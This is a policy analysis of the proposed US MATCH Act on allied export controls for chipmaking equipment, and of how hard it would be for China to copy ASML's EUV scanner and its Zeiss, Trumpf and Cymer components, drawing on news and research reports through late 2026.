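Congress may pass the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act within weeks. It would make allies copy US controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American controls on their own exports. It also covers Iran, North Korea and Russia. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts, Democratic Senator Andy Kim and Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026).

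The bill exists in several versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in committee in April, works like this:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that need controls.
2. Meanwhile, they ask allies to restrict exports of the equipment to China and of any item within US reach to those factories. They also ask allies to require licences for servicing.
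3. After 240 days, the agencies tell Congress which allies have complied. The Commerce Secretary can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. For every ally that hasn't complied, the Commerce Department imposes US controls on exports from that country and on servicing at the listed factories.

Parts are central to this text. In step 1 the agencies must assess a list of candidates that includes optics, lasers and DUV light sources, but they don't have to find that any of them qualify. EUV parts would qualify without an assessment, because the definition of chokepoint equipment includes every component specified in entry 3B001. It also includes parts for machines for which the US or an ally already presumes it will refuse a licence.

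The text gets around the limits on US authority in several ways. It lowers the threshold for American content from 25% to zero, so a single controlled American part would bring a foreign product under US jurisdiction. It also covers any foreign product containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology. That would include almost all electronics, among them Trumpf's laser and any Zeiss mirror module fitted with sensors. A bare mirror has no chips, so the US would still need some American content or technology in the mirror or its production.

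Regulators could also control the finished machine through its parts, by restricting the "end-uses of essential components" that US law already covers. For example, the US could let Cymer keep supplying ASML only on condition that no scanner with a Cymer source goes to a listed factory. It wouldn't have to prove anything about the scanner's content.

The text also restricts the servicing of machines already in China. It defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice, and requires a licence for all of it at the listed factories. Regulators could base this on an existing US rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service an item they know was involved in an export violation. Chinese makers of chip equipment also count as listed factories, so the same ban would stop parts from allied countries from reaching a company trying to build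 its own scanner. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are largely exempt.

### Which text Congress is considering

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the bill Ricketts introduced, is stricter and faster. It covers components of chipmaking equipment in general, without naming optics or lasers, and lists all immersion DUV machines by name. A tool would escape the bill's general test for chokepoints only if, when the Act passes, Chinese firms can meet 75% of demand from the restricted countries with a product that chipmakers elsewhere would use as readily as the market leader's. No Chinese EUV mirror or scanner is close to meeting that standard.

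Congress leaders plan to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators hadn't published the combined text by 5 December, so the last column of this table relies on news reports, and a dash marks a term that they don't give:

| | House substitute, April | Senate bill, April | Compromise, December |
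|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 240 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 60 days | 90 days | – |
| Licences to export listed equipment | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial | – |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| US content that triggers control | Any controlled US part | Any US part | – |
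| Optics and lasers | Named as candidates | Covered if they qualify as components | – |
| Expiry | After five years | None | – |

The compromise seems to take its deadline from the Senate and its servicing rule from the House. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that allies would have 150 days and that negotiators had softened the servicing rule, so ASML would need US permission rather than face an outright ban. How much softer the rule is depends on how often the US grants permission. Even the House text, which mostly requires only a licence, has a clause on annual reports that implies officials should normally refuse.

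Baumgartner's June proposal to add the measure to the House defence bill keeps the House's 240-day deadline and the list naming optics and lasers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Senate's managers reportedly put a version into their own package of amendments in July (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

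On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. His support removed the last known obstacle among senior lawmakers. Faisal describes it as the final approval the measures needed and says that leaders could release the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

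After allies and American companies complained, the sponsors removed some restrictions from earlier versions of the bill but kept a countrywide one on ASML's immersion DUV machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The sponsors care most about DUV because the Netherlands already refuses to let EUV scanners go to China. For the same reason, the bill would change less for EUV parts than its list of optics and lasers suggests. Mainly, it would give the US government its own claim over those parts, whatever the Dutch or German government decides.

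### The dispute with the allies

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. It holds that each country should decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament backed the government in late November, according to a Chinese news report (快科技, 2026, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*). Some of them wanted European measures to protect ASML. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

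The EU has taken the same side. According to 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should negotiate export controls rather than impose them unilaterally. A senior European official said the White House had answered EU complaints by describing the bill as Congress's own initiative. The allies therefore have no obvious partner for the negotiation they want.

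ASML argues that cutting China off would backfire by speeding up Chinese work on rival equipment. It also has a lot to lose, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, close to everything ASML would sell there in a year. But ASML would presumably keep some of that business, such as sales to foreign-owned factories and sales of equipment the bill doesn't cover. JPMorgan's estimate, which 葉 reports, is lower, at 10% of ASML's expected revenue for 2028.

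The sponsors reply that softer methods have been given enough time. The US has often adopted controls first and then given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, and Congress now considers that grace period over, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. If ASML defied the new rules, the US could cut it off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets. Ricketts insists that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop the country from building its own chip industry, which is nearly the opposite of what ASML predicts.

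Supporters are especially keen on the servicing rules. DUV scanners need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group linked to the think tank, argues that ending it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If so, the law would work mainly by cutting off parts and engineers rather than new machines. But a loosely applied licence requirement wouldn't have that effect, and negotiators have softened the servicing provision. In July, Beijing called the whole package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

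### Where Germany stands

Germany has been much less visible in this dispute, although two of the three suppliers are German. According to 葉, EU countries' trade ministers objected along with the Commission, but the statements that have drawn attention came from The Hague and Brussels. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the US was urging Germany to join the controls that the Netherlands and Japan had adopted, with Zeiss's components in mind.

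The MATCH Act would put Germany under the same deadline as the Netherlands. Both the House and Senate texts apply to any friendly country that produces covered equipment, and both define equipment to include components. Germany would qualify because of Zeiss's optics, even though nobody builds a complete EUV scanner there.

Germany could meet some of the demands without much trouble. Under the EU list, Zeiss and Trumpf already need a licence to sell EUV parts to China, and both say their EUV business is exclusively with ASML, so a formal policy of refusing such sales would lose them little. Restricting servicing would be harder, because German law doesn't generally require a licence to help a civilian chip factory repair its machines. Germany would have to adopt a new rule or let the United States apply its own.

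### What export law leaves out

All of these laws work by blocking exports to certain buyers, so they don't limit sales to permitted ones. Even if Congress passed the MATCH Act in its strictest form, Zeiss could still double its mirror output, as long as the scanners that use them went to Taiwan, South Korea or Arizona.

European governments could enforce part of a freeze with their existing powers. EUV scanners for Taiwan and South Korea already need export licences, and EU law lets governments consider their foreign and security policy when they decide on an application. A government that had joined a freeze could refuse every application. But Intel makes chips with EUV in Ireland, and a scanner that ASML sends there never leaves the EU, so it needs no export licence. US export rules likewise don't cover a Cymer source that goes from San Diego to a chip factory in Arizona, unless it leaves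 the country on the way to be built into a scanner.

The deliveries that matter most for a freeze at the suppliers go from Zeiss in Oberkochen and Trumpf in Ditzingen to ASML in Veldhoven, so they also stay inside the EU. EU treaties generally forbid member states from restricting exports to one another, with an exception for public security. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act could fit that exception. It lets the economics ministry block individual transactions, including those with other EU countries, if they endanger Germany's essential security interests. The ministry would have to show that delivering mirrors to ASML endangers those interests, which is a very different argument from saying that the mirrors shouldn't go to China. Such an order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation.

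## Are the parts harder to copy than the scanner?

China's effort to build its own EUV scanner is the best available test of how hard the parts are to copy. Chinese engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip by the end of that year. The mirrors look like the hardest single part to copy. Several Chinese groups are working on light sources that don't need Trumpf's laser. Some analysts think getting all the parts to work together will take longer than making any one of them.

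### Two views of the main obstacle

On one view, the scanner is hard to copy because a few of its parts are. Zeiss took more than a decade to put EUV mirrors into series production and had to design its own measuring machines to do it. Trumpf and Cymer took about as long to reach 250 W of EUV power. If this view is right, anyone who got hold of those parts could build a scanner fairly soon.

In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) accept that each major part could be an industrial challenge in its own right, but think that making the parts work together is harder. Each part has to perform while those around it give off heat, vibration, contamination and electromagnetic interference. The mask, for example, accelerates as hard as a car that reaches 100 km/h in a fraction of a second, and it has to do so without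 shaking the mirrors. The machine also has to stay within its tolerances for months, and even passing traffic can disturb it.

ASML learned to manage this over decades of tests and failures, and nobody wrote much of it down. Gilli and colleagues describe a service engineer who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and caught a fault that would have stopped the machine. ASML trains such engineers for nearly a year before letting them work alone. No one person knows how to build the entire scanner, so a rival can't learn it by hiring a few people or taking a machine apart. A rival would also face the same problem with resists and mask blanks, which their makers tune to the scanner over years.

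The two views overlap more than they seem to. Gilli and colleagues put an EUV system at roughly 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems. Trumpf counts more than 457,000 in its laser, which would be about two thirds of the total. Much of the integration therefore happens inside the suppliers, so copying one of their components is an integration problem too. Trumpf had to stop reflected light from wrecking its seed lasers, and Zeiss has to hold a set of heavy mirrors almost perfectly still.

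The disagreement matters for a freeze because different evaders lack different things. China lacks both the parts and ASML's experience. If ASML or the Dutch government abandoned the freeze, ASML would need only the parts, since it already has the experience. A new rival that could buy from Zeiss and Trumpf would need only the experience. A rule at the suppliers would therefore delay ASML for as long as it takes to replace their parts. If the rule covered only ASML, the rival would be delayed only by the time it needs to integrate the parts.

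### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gave the first detailed account of the Chinese machine. Former ASML engineers built it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's scanners. After failing to match the size of an ASML machine, they made theirs many times larger to get more power, and it now nearly fills a factory floor.

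Reuters' account rests mainly on two unnamed people who know the project. They say Huawei coordinates the work. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government answered Reuters' questions. The *Global Times*, a newspaper close to the Communist Party, attacked the report but didn't deny that the laboratory exists, according to Asia Times.

The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff who work under false names. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed. The two people told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This supports Gilli and colleagues' point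 about unwritten knowledge, but it also means some of that knowledge has already reached China.

Many of the prototype's parts were made outside China. The team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand and uses restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. So the prototype is weak evidence that China can make the parts itself, and salvage couldn't supply a production line for long.

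The same two people say the machine lags behind ASML's largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. This is the most direct evidence that mirrors are the main obstacle. But the integration problems that Gilli and colleagues expect may not have appeared yet, because until the optics form a sharp image, nobody can test whether the machine would keep printing good chips for months.

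### What has emerged since

In March 2026 the heads of three large Chinese chip firms described the problem much as Gilli and colleagues do. They lead the equipment maker Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean. Reuters' *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* (2026) reports on an article they wrote with leading semiconductor institutes. The article said that separate Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in laser light sources, optics and the wafer stage (the table that moves the wafer), but that combining these into a complete system was still a challenge for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The executives wanted the government to create a Chinese ASML with unified control of money and staff. Their companies could benefit from such a programme, which gives them a reason to present the problem as one of coordination. They didn't say that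 the separate parts were good enough for production.

In June the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence was public by late July, according to Gilli and colleagues. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the rumour was ridiculed. If a machine did arrive, Gilli and colleagues expect it would speed up work on individual parts and reveal some design choices, but not supply the experience needed to build or run one.

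Huawei executive Richard Yu has since confirmed that Chinese EUV tools are in development, at a media roundtable that Huawei (2026) held on 3 October. He gave no date, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that Yu also acknowledged that China still relies on DUV and that advanced chips need EUV. That admission carries some weight because Huawei had just launched phones whose chips it redesigned to make up for the lack of EUV. Yu didn't say whether the prototype had printed anything.

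### Chinese mirrors

The prototype's optics come from the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to one of Reuters' sources, the institute made the prototype operational by getting EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need significant refinement. In a March 2025 recruitment notice, the institute offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan and another 1 million yuan for themselves. These terms suggest that it was short of people with the right skills.

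Reuters gives no figure for the accuracy or reflectivity of the Changchun mirrors, so it's hard to tell how far behind Zeiss's they are. Getting light through a set of mirrors mainly takes good coatings, but forming a sharp image also requires shaping and measuring the glass precisely, which is far harder. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* also identifies the mirrors as an obstacle and says that Chinese suppliers apparently can't make them as smooth as Zeiss's.

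A country could avoid mirrors by drawing circuits with a beam of electrons. The city of Hangzhou announced such a machine in 2025 and said it could draw lines 8 nm wide. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the beam has to cover the wafer point by point, while a scanner projects a whole pattern at once. Electron beams are useful for research and for making masks, but they're far too slow to make AI chips in large numbers.

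### Chinese light sources

The light source offers more ways around the Western suppliers. Lin Nan, one of the recruits Reuters names, worked on light sources at ASML before returning to China in 2021. His team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The team heats tin with a solid-state laser, which produces light in a crystal instead of a gas. A columnist quoted in Asia Times says the team chose this approach because Chinese industry already uses such lasers widely and because it avoids patents on carbon dioxide laser systems.

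Lin Nan's team reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42%, slightly better than the 3.2% that ARCNL, a Dutch research centre for nanolithography, reached in a comparable experiment in 2019. ASML's 250 W source converted 6%. The team puts the commercial standard at 5.5% and thinks its own method could eventually reach 6%. The team's laser emits at 1,064 nm, a tenth of the wavelength of Trumpf's, so the plasma absorbs more of the EUV light.

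Lower efficiency can be offset with a stronger laser. ASML's 250 W source needed 21.5 kW on the tin. With 3.42% conversion and the same losses everywhere else, it would have needed:

21.5 kW × 6 / 3.42 = 38 kW

Lin Nan's laser produces enough energy per pulse, up to 600 millijoules, compared with about 430 for the main pulses in ASML's 250 W source. But ASML's source fires 50,000 times a second, and 600-millijoule pulses at that rate would require an average power of 30 kW. Asia Times compares the laboratory laser's power to that of a tattoo-removal device. Lin Nan's team has come fairly close to ASML on efficiency, but most of the work on sustained power remains.

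At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group uses the laser only to vaporise the tin. An electric discharge between electrodes then turns the vapour into plasma, so the method doesn't need a powerful laser. Chinese media put its EUV output at around 100 W, according to Asia Times. ASML's best sources produce almost 600 W, and its customers had 100 W sources in the mid-2010s. Analysts doubt that the Harbin method can reach much higher power, and companies usually use it to inspect masks or test resists.

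The newest EUV light source comes from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup founded in 2024. In October 2026 it exhibited a prototype with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* cites the company's product page, which lists a model with a 1,000 W drive laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation. The company describes this model as a low-power source, and EconoTimes couldn't confirm that it was the one on display.

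Langdao's 15 W may not be comparable with ASML's 250 W, which counts only the light that reaches the opening into the scanner. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives Langdao's conversion efficiency as above 2%, or at least 20 W of EUV light from a 1,000 W laser. In ASML's source, only about a fifth of the usable light from the plasma reaches the scanner. With similar losses, Langdao would need a conversion efficiency of nearly 8% to deliver 15 W there, and it would presumably have said so if it had beaten ASML's 6%. Langdao more likely measures its light closer to the plasma, where ASML's 250 W source produces about 1,290 W. ASML's output would then be 86 times Langdao's, not 17 times as in the headline figures.

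The Langdao source also varies more than a production source. HardverFokusz.hu reports a plasma stability of 3%, while a production source has to keep its energy error below 0.5% on every field it prints. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest a large difference. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) names output power and long-term stability as the main remaining challenges. Langdao is already developing a more powerful model, which HardverFokusz.hu says has passed proof of principle.

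Some Chinese commentators think the startup's speed matters most. 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度* argues that a two-year-old company was able to build an EUV source because it could draw on a deep domestic supply chain. If so, other Chinese firms could do the same. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is less impressed. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that the South Korean firm Esol could just as truthfully say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, and that this would mean little for commercial production.

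Chinese laboratories also have reasons to announce results early. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes help attract funding. CSIS says local governments and firms have the same incentives, and that past claims of Chinese 5 nm capability have been disproven. But CSIS published its analysis before Reuters reported the prototype, and China had kept that machine secret, so the habit of exaggerating isn't a reason to dismiss it.

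### Light from particle accelerators

A particle accelerator could make EUV light without tin or a drive laser. It sends electrons at almost the speed of light past a row of magnets, whose alternating poles make the electrons wiggle and give off light. The electrons normally emit light independently, but if they travel in bunches much shorter than the light's wavelength, their waves line up and the light becomes far brighter. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are pursuing a version called steady-state microbunching, which keeps these bunches circulating in a ring. Gilli and colleagues write that the project is moving from a laboratory demonstration towards a dedicated facility.

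They consider such a leap China's most rational bet, because ASML's long experience with tin would then matter little. But they say that no accelerator source is close to replacing ASML's, and that each would bring its own integration problems.

The American company xLight wants to sell EUV light from a particle accelerator as a shared utility for a whole factory, according to Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*. ASML has so far preferred to raise the power of its tin sources, and Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reports that it is staying with its 1,000 W design.

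The routes differ in which Western supplier they would replace:

| Route | Reported efficiency or power | Trumpf's laser | Cymer's source | EUV mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's source | 6%; over 500 W in scanners | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Lin Nan's solid-state laser | 3.42% | Not needed | Needs a copy of the droplet generator and vessel | Needed |
| Langdao | Above 2%; above 15 W | Not needed | Replaced by its own design | Needed |
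| Harbin discharge | About 100 W | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Accelerator | No figure for a scanner yet | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The mirrors are the only part needed in every row, because they carry the light to the mask and form the image on the wafer, however the light is made. A rule at Trumpf or Cymer would hold back a new scanner maker only until one of these routes worked, while a rule at Zeiss would hold it back whichever route it took.

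Less reflective mirrors also make the light problem worse. If each of ten mirrors reflected 60% of the light instead of the 67% that Zeiss's reflect, Harbin's 100 W source would expose wafers only about as quickly as a 33 W source with Zeiss's mirrors.

### What the forecasts predict

The forecasts range from 2028 to about 2041, partly because they cover different milestones. According to Reuters, the government backing the prototype aims to make working chips with it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date is for mass production. *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (Köhler, 2026) reports that industry insiders expect competitive series production to take considerably longer.

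The longest forecast, that China would need 15 years to develop its own EUV scanner, doesn't seem to have come from Zeiss, though it is usually presented as Zeiss's estimate. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip business, gave an interview to Bloomberg TV at the Semicon Taiwan trade fair in early September 2026. According to 권 (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*, he was responding to the forecast when he called it reasonable, or a "reasonable assumption" in the English wording of *China lags ASML by 15 years in key chipmaking technology*. He also said that China's progress was hard to measure.

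Headlines then reported his answer as China being 15 years behind, which is a different claim, as in 自由時報's *德國蔡司：中國在頂尖晶片製造設備領域落後15年* (2026). If China needs 15 more years, it will have a scanner in about 2041. If it is 15 years behind, it is where ASML was in 2011, when customers had 10 W sources. ASML reached volume production about eight years later, and at the same pace China would do so in about 2034.

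Rohmund's commercial interests could have biased his forecast in either direction. In the same interview he opposed wider controls on DUV equipment. A long forecast makes new controls look unnecessary and reassures anyone who depends on Zeiss's lead. But he also argued that controls speed up Chinese innovation, and a short forecast would have supported that argument better.

Analysts at the bank UBS wrote in the same week that China was probably at least ten years from its own EUV technology, 自由時報 reports. They had reviewed Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, and noted that ASML took about 15 years from 2004 to reach volume production, according to 快科技's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026). ASML's history is at best a rough guide to how long China will need. Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has an advantage because commercial EUV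 already exists. Chinese engineers know which of the early approaches worked. But China can't buy from the world's best suppliers, as ASML could.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has also given a figure of 10 to 15 years. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* shows that he was describing China's lag in chipmaking as a whole, which he attributed to the ban on EUV exports, rather than forecasting when a Chinese scanner would appear.

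| Who | When | What they expect | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | 2028 | Working chips from the prototype | Sets ambitious targets for its own project |
| People close to the project | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype | Inside knowledge, but anonymous |
| Langdao's exhibition staff | 2029 to 2031 | Mass production of their light source | Selling the source |
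| UBS analysts | 2036 or later | China's own EUV technology | Advise investors in chip companies |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | After 2036 | A viable Chinese scanner | South Korean firms compete with Chinese chipmakers |
| Rohmund of Zeiss | About 2041 | A Chinese-developed scanner | Sells optics to ASML and opposes wider controls |

All of these could be right. At ASML, 17 or 18 years passed between the first working prototype, in 2001, and the first commercial chips, in 2018 and 2019, though heise online notes that research partners had machines from 2006. A Chinese prototype could print its first chip in 2030 and still be a decade away from making AI chips in useful numbers, the step that would undermine a freeze.

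### Waiting for the slowest part

Different teams can develop the parts at the same time, so their development times don't add up. The copy has to wait for the slowest part, and then for whatever integration work is left:

time to a usable copy = time for the slowest part + remaining integration time

ASML's history fits the formula, with the light source as the slowest part. Zeiss shipped its first series-production optics in 2012, but the 250 W source wasn't ready until the end of 2017. Commercial chips followed within about two years because ASML and its customers had already spent years running scanners with weaker sources. In China, the mirrors may be the last part to be ready.

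The example below applies the formula to the two views, counting in years from the end of 2026. The numbers are illustrative, chosen so that both cases end in the same year:

| | Mirrors are hardest | Integration is hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | 10 | 5 |
| Light source | 5 | 4 |
| Wafer stage and everything else | 3 | 3 |
| Wait for the slowest part | 10 | 5 |
| Remaining integration | 2 | 7 |
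| **Usable copy after** | **12** | **12** |

Both cases produce a usable scanner at the end of 2038, so a forecast of the date alone can't settle which view is right. The cases differ in what would change the date:

| Change | Mirrors are hardest | Integration is hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 12 years |
| Light source takes half as long | 12 years | 12 years |
| China obtains usable mirrors at once | 7 years | 11 years |
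| Integration takes half as long | 11 years | 8.5 years |
| ASML defects and lacks only mirrors | 10 years | 5 years |
| A rival can buy every part but has no help from ASML | 2 years | 7 years |

The mirrors take longer than the light source in either case, so a breakthrough in the source would not give China a scanner any sooner. News such as Langdao's is therefore little help in predicting when China will have one, unless the source turns out to be the slowest part.

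The last two rows bear on where to enforce a freeze. If the mirrors are hardest to copy, withholding them would stop an ASML that broke the freeze for ten years, while a rule at ASML alone would delay a rival supplied with the parts by only two. If integration is hardest, the rule at ASML would work for seven years and withholding the mirrors for five. ASML might replace the mirrors faster than China could, because it helped develop Zeiss's measuring machines and owns an optics company in Berlin.

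The available evidence fits the first case somewhat better. People inside the project blame the optics, and every alternative light source still needs mirrors. The DUV scanner that reportedly uses Zeiss lenses also suggests that a Chinese company could build most of a machine before it could replace the optics. Engineers can also start integration before the parts are perfect, using a prototype to find out how the parts disturb one another. But this evidence doesn't show how long integration will take once the optics work, and the Chinese executives who called integration unsolved know the industry well.

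A freeze could shorten the integration time. If it stopped TSMC, Samsung and Intel from buying new scanners, they might start helping someone copy the machine by sharing their experience of running it. ASML might also lay off engineers whose work had ended, and China has already shown that it will pay well for them. Mirrors would be less exposed, because a polisher who left Zeiss would no longer have its vacuum chamber.

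### Could AI speed up the work?

Neither Reuters' account of the prototype nor Gilli and colleagues' analysis mentions AI systems helping the engineers. The forecasts based on ASML's history assume, in effect, that engineering still proceeds at the pace of 2004 to 2019. That assumption may be wrong because AI has improved so much since then, but no published measurement from the Chinese programme shows how much time AI has saved.

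Because the slowest part sets the date, AI would bring it forward only if it sped up the mirrors or the integration. It could plausibly help with integration, where engineers trace faults through readings from thousands of sensors and adjust control software. It could also help polishers plan each correction, so that a mirror needed fewer rounds. The physical steps are harder to speed up. Zeiss needed more than a year to make one high-NA mirror, and testing whether a collector lasts 100 billion pulses takes at least 23 days of firing the source.

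## Are parts easier to divert than scanners, and could inspectors count them?

Parts are easier to divert than complete scanners because they are lighter and chip factories legitimately need a steady supply of spares. Zeiss lenses have reportedly turned up in a Chinese DUV scanner, though Zeiss says it doesn't sell to the scanner's maker. No public evidence shows that an EUV scanner or a set of EUV mirrors has reached China. Inspectors could probably count EUV optics and drive lasers exactly, because only a few dozen of each leave the factory in a year. Collectors would be harder to count because they wear out and need replacing.

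### What inspectors would have to watch

An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and travels on several planes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. It also needs constant service from ASML's engineers. Anyone who diverted one would have to move it, reassemble it and keep it running without the only company that has ever done so. The parts are much lighter:

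| Item | Approximate weight | Regular replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scanner | 180 tonnes | No |
| Drive laser | 17 to 20 tonnes | Modules only |
| Projection optics (six mirrors in a frame) | 2 tonnes | No |
| Single projection mirror | Tens of kilograms | No |
| Collector | Not published | Several times a year, on 2019 figures |

The lightest parts are of little use alone. One projection mirror can't form an image, and a collector is useless without the rest of the light source. To finish a new scanner, a diverter would need the projection optics and the illuminator, which together weigh about 3.5 tonnes, still only 2% of the scanner's weight.

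### The Zeiss lenses in a Chinese scanner

In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Yuliangsheng's DUV scanner uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Yuliangsheng grew out of SiCarrier, which the newspaper has linked closely to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation with it.

Nobody has said publicly where these particular lenses came from. People in the industry pointed to China's second-hand market, where, according to TNW's summary, they say buyers could get such lenses. TrendForce (2026) uses the more cautious "could potentially". Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* gives the same account. All three rely on the *Financial Times*, so they don't corroborate one another, and none of them alleges that anyone broke the law.

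A second-hand source is plausible because China has many legally imported scanners with Zeiss lenses. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems to China in 2024. A lens from an older imported scanner could reach Yuliangsheng without crossing a border, where exporters normally need a licence. The committee wants equipment makers to sell only to final users, notify the US government of their exports and adopt location tracking. But a tracker on a scanner wouldn't necessarily reveal that someone had removed its lens.

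If the report is right, a Zeiss lens works in a scanner that ASML didn't design, at least well enough for testing. This weakens the argument that optics are useless outside their original machine.

But reusing lenses or EUV mirrors adds to total capacity only if they were spares or came from a scanner that was broken, idle or retired. If China took a lens from a working ASML scanner, that scanner could no longer print, so China would gain one machine and lose a better one. Moving a set of EUV mirrors from one working scanner to another wouldn't raise the world total either, though it could move the capacity somewhere that inspectors can't see.

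### How many DUV scanners China makes

Yuliangsheng expects to build 12 DUV scanners by the end of 2026, according to TNW. If all of them use Zeiss lenses, it needs to get 12 lenses from a source other than Zeiss.

The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story from July, gives different numbers. It names the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna as the company leading production of immersion DUV scanners, and cites a report in The Information that a state-backed Shanghai company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older scanner maker, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Adding the 5 and the 12 could therefore count some machines twice.

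Either number is small next to the 279 lithography systems other than EUV scanners that ASML sold in 2025. But production is new for China, whose manufacturers had previously made little progress in lithography. SMEE did best in i-line scanners, an older type that uses 365 nm light, and CSIS puts its world market share there at 4%. A 2015 Chinese roadmap, which the House committee reproduces, called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. According to Reuters, China met the first target about a year late.

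The new Chinese scanners are still unproven. The chipmaker SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). TNW reports that it is a 28 nm tool, which SMIC combines with multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips. Chinese factories have bought some domestic scanners but still use ASML's for production. UBS likens China's lithography to ASML's in about 2004. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan expects the Chinese machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

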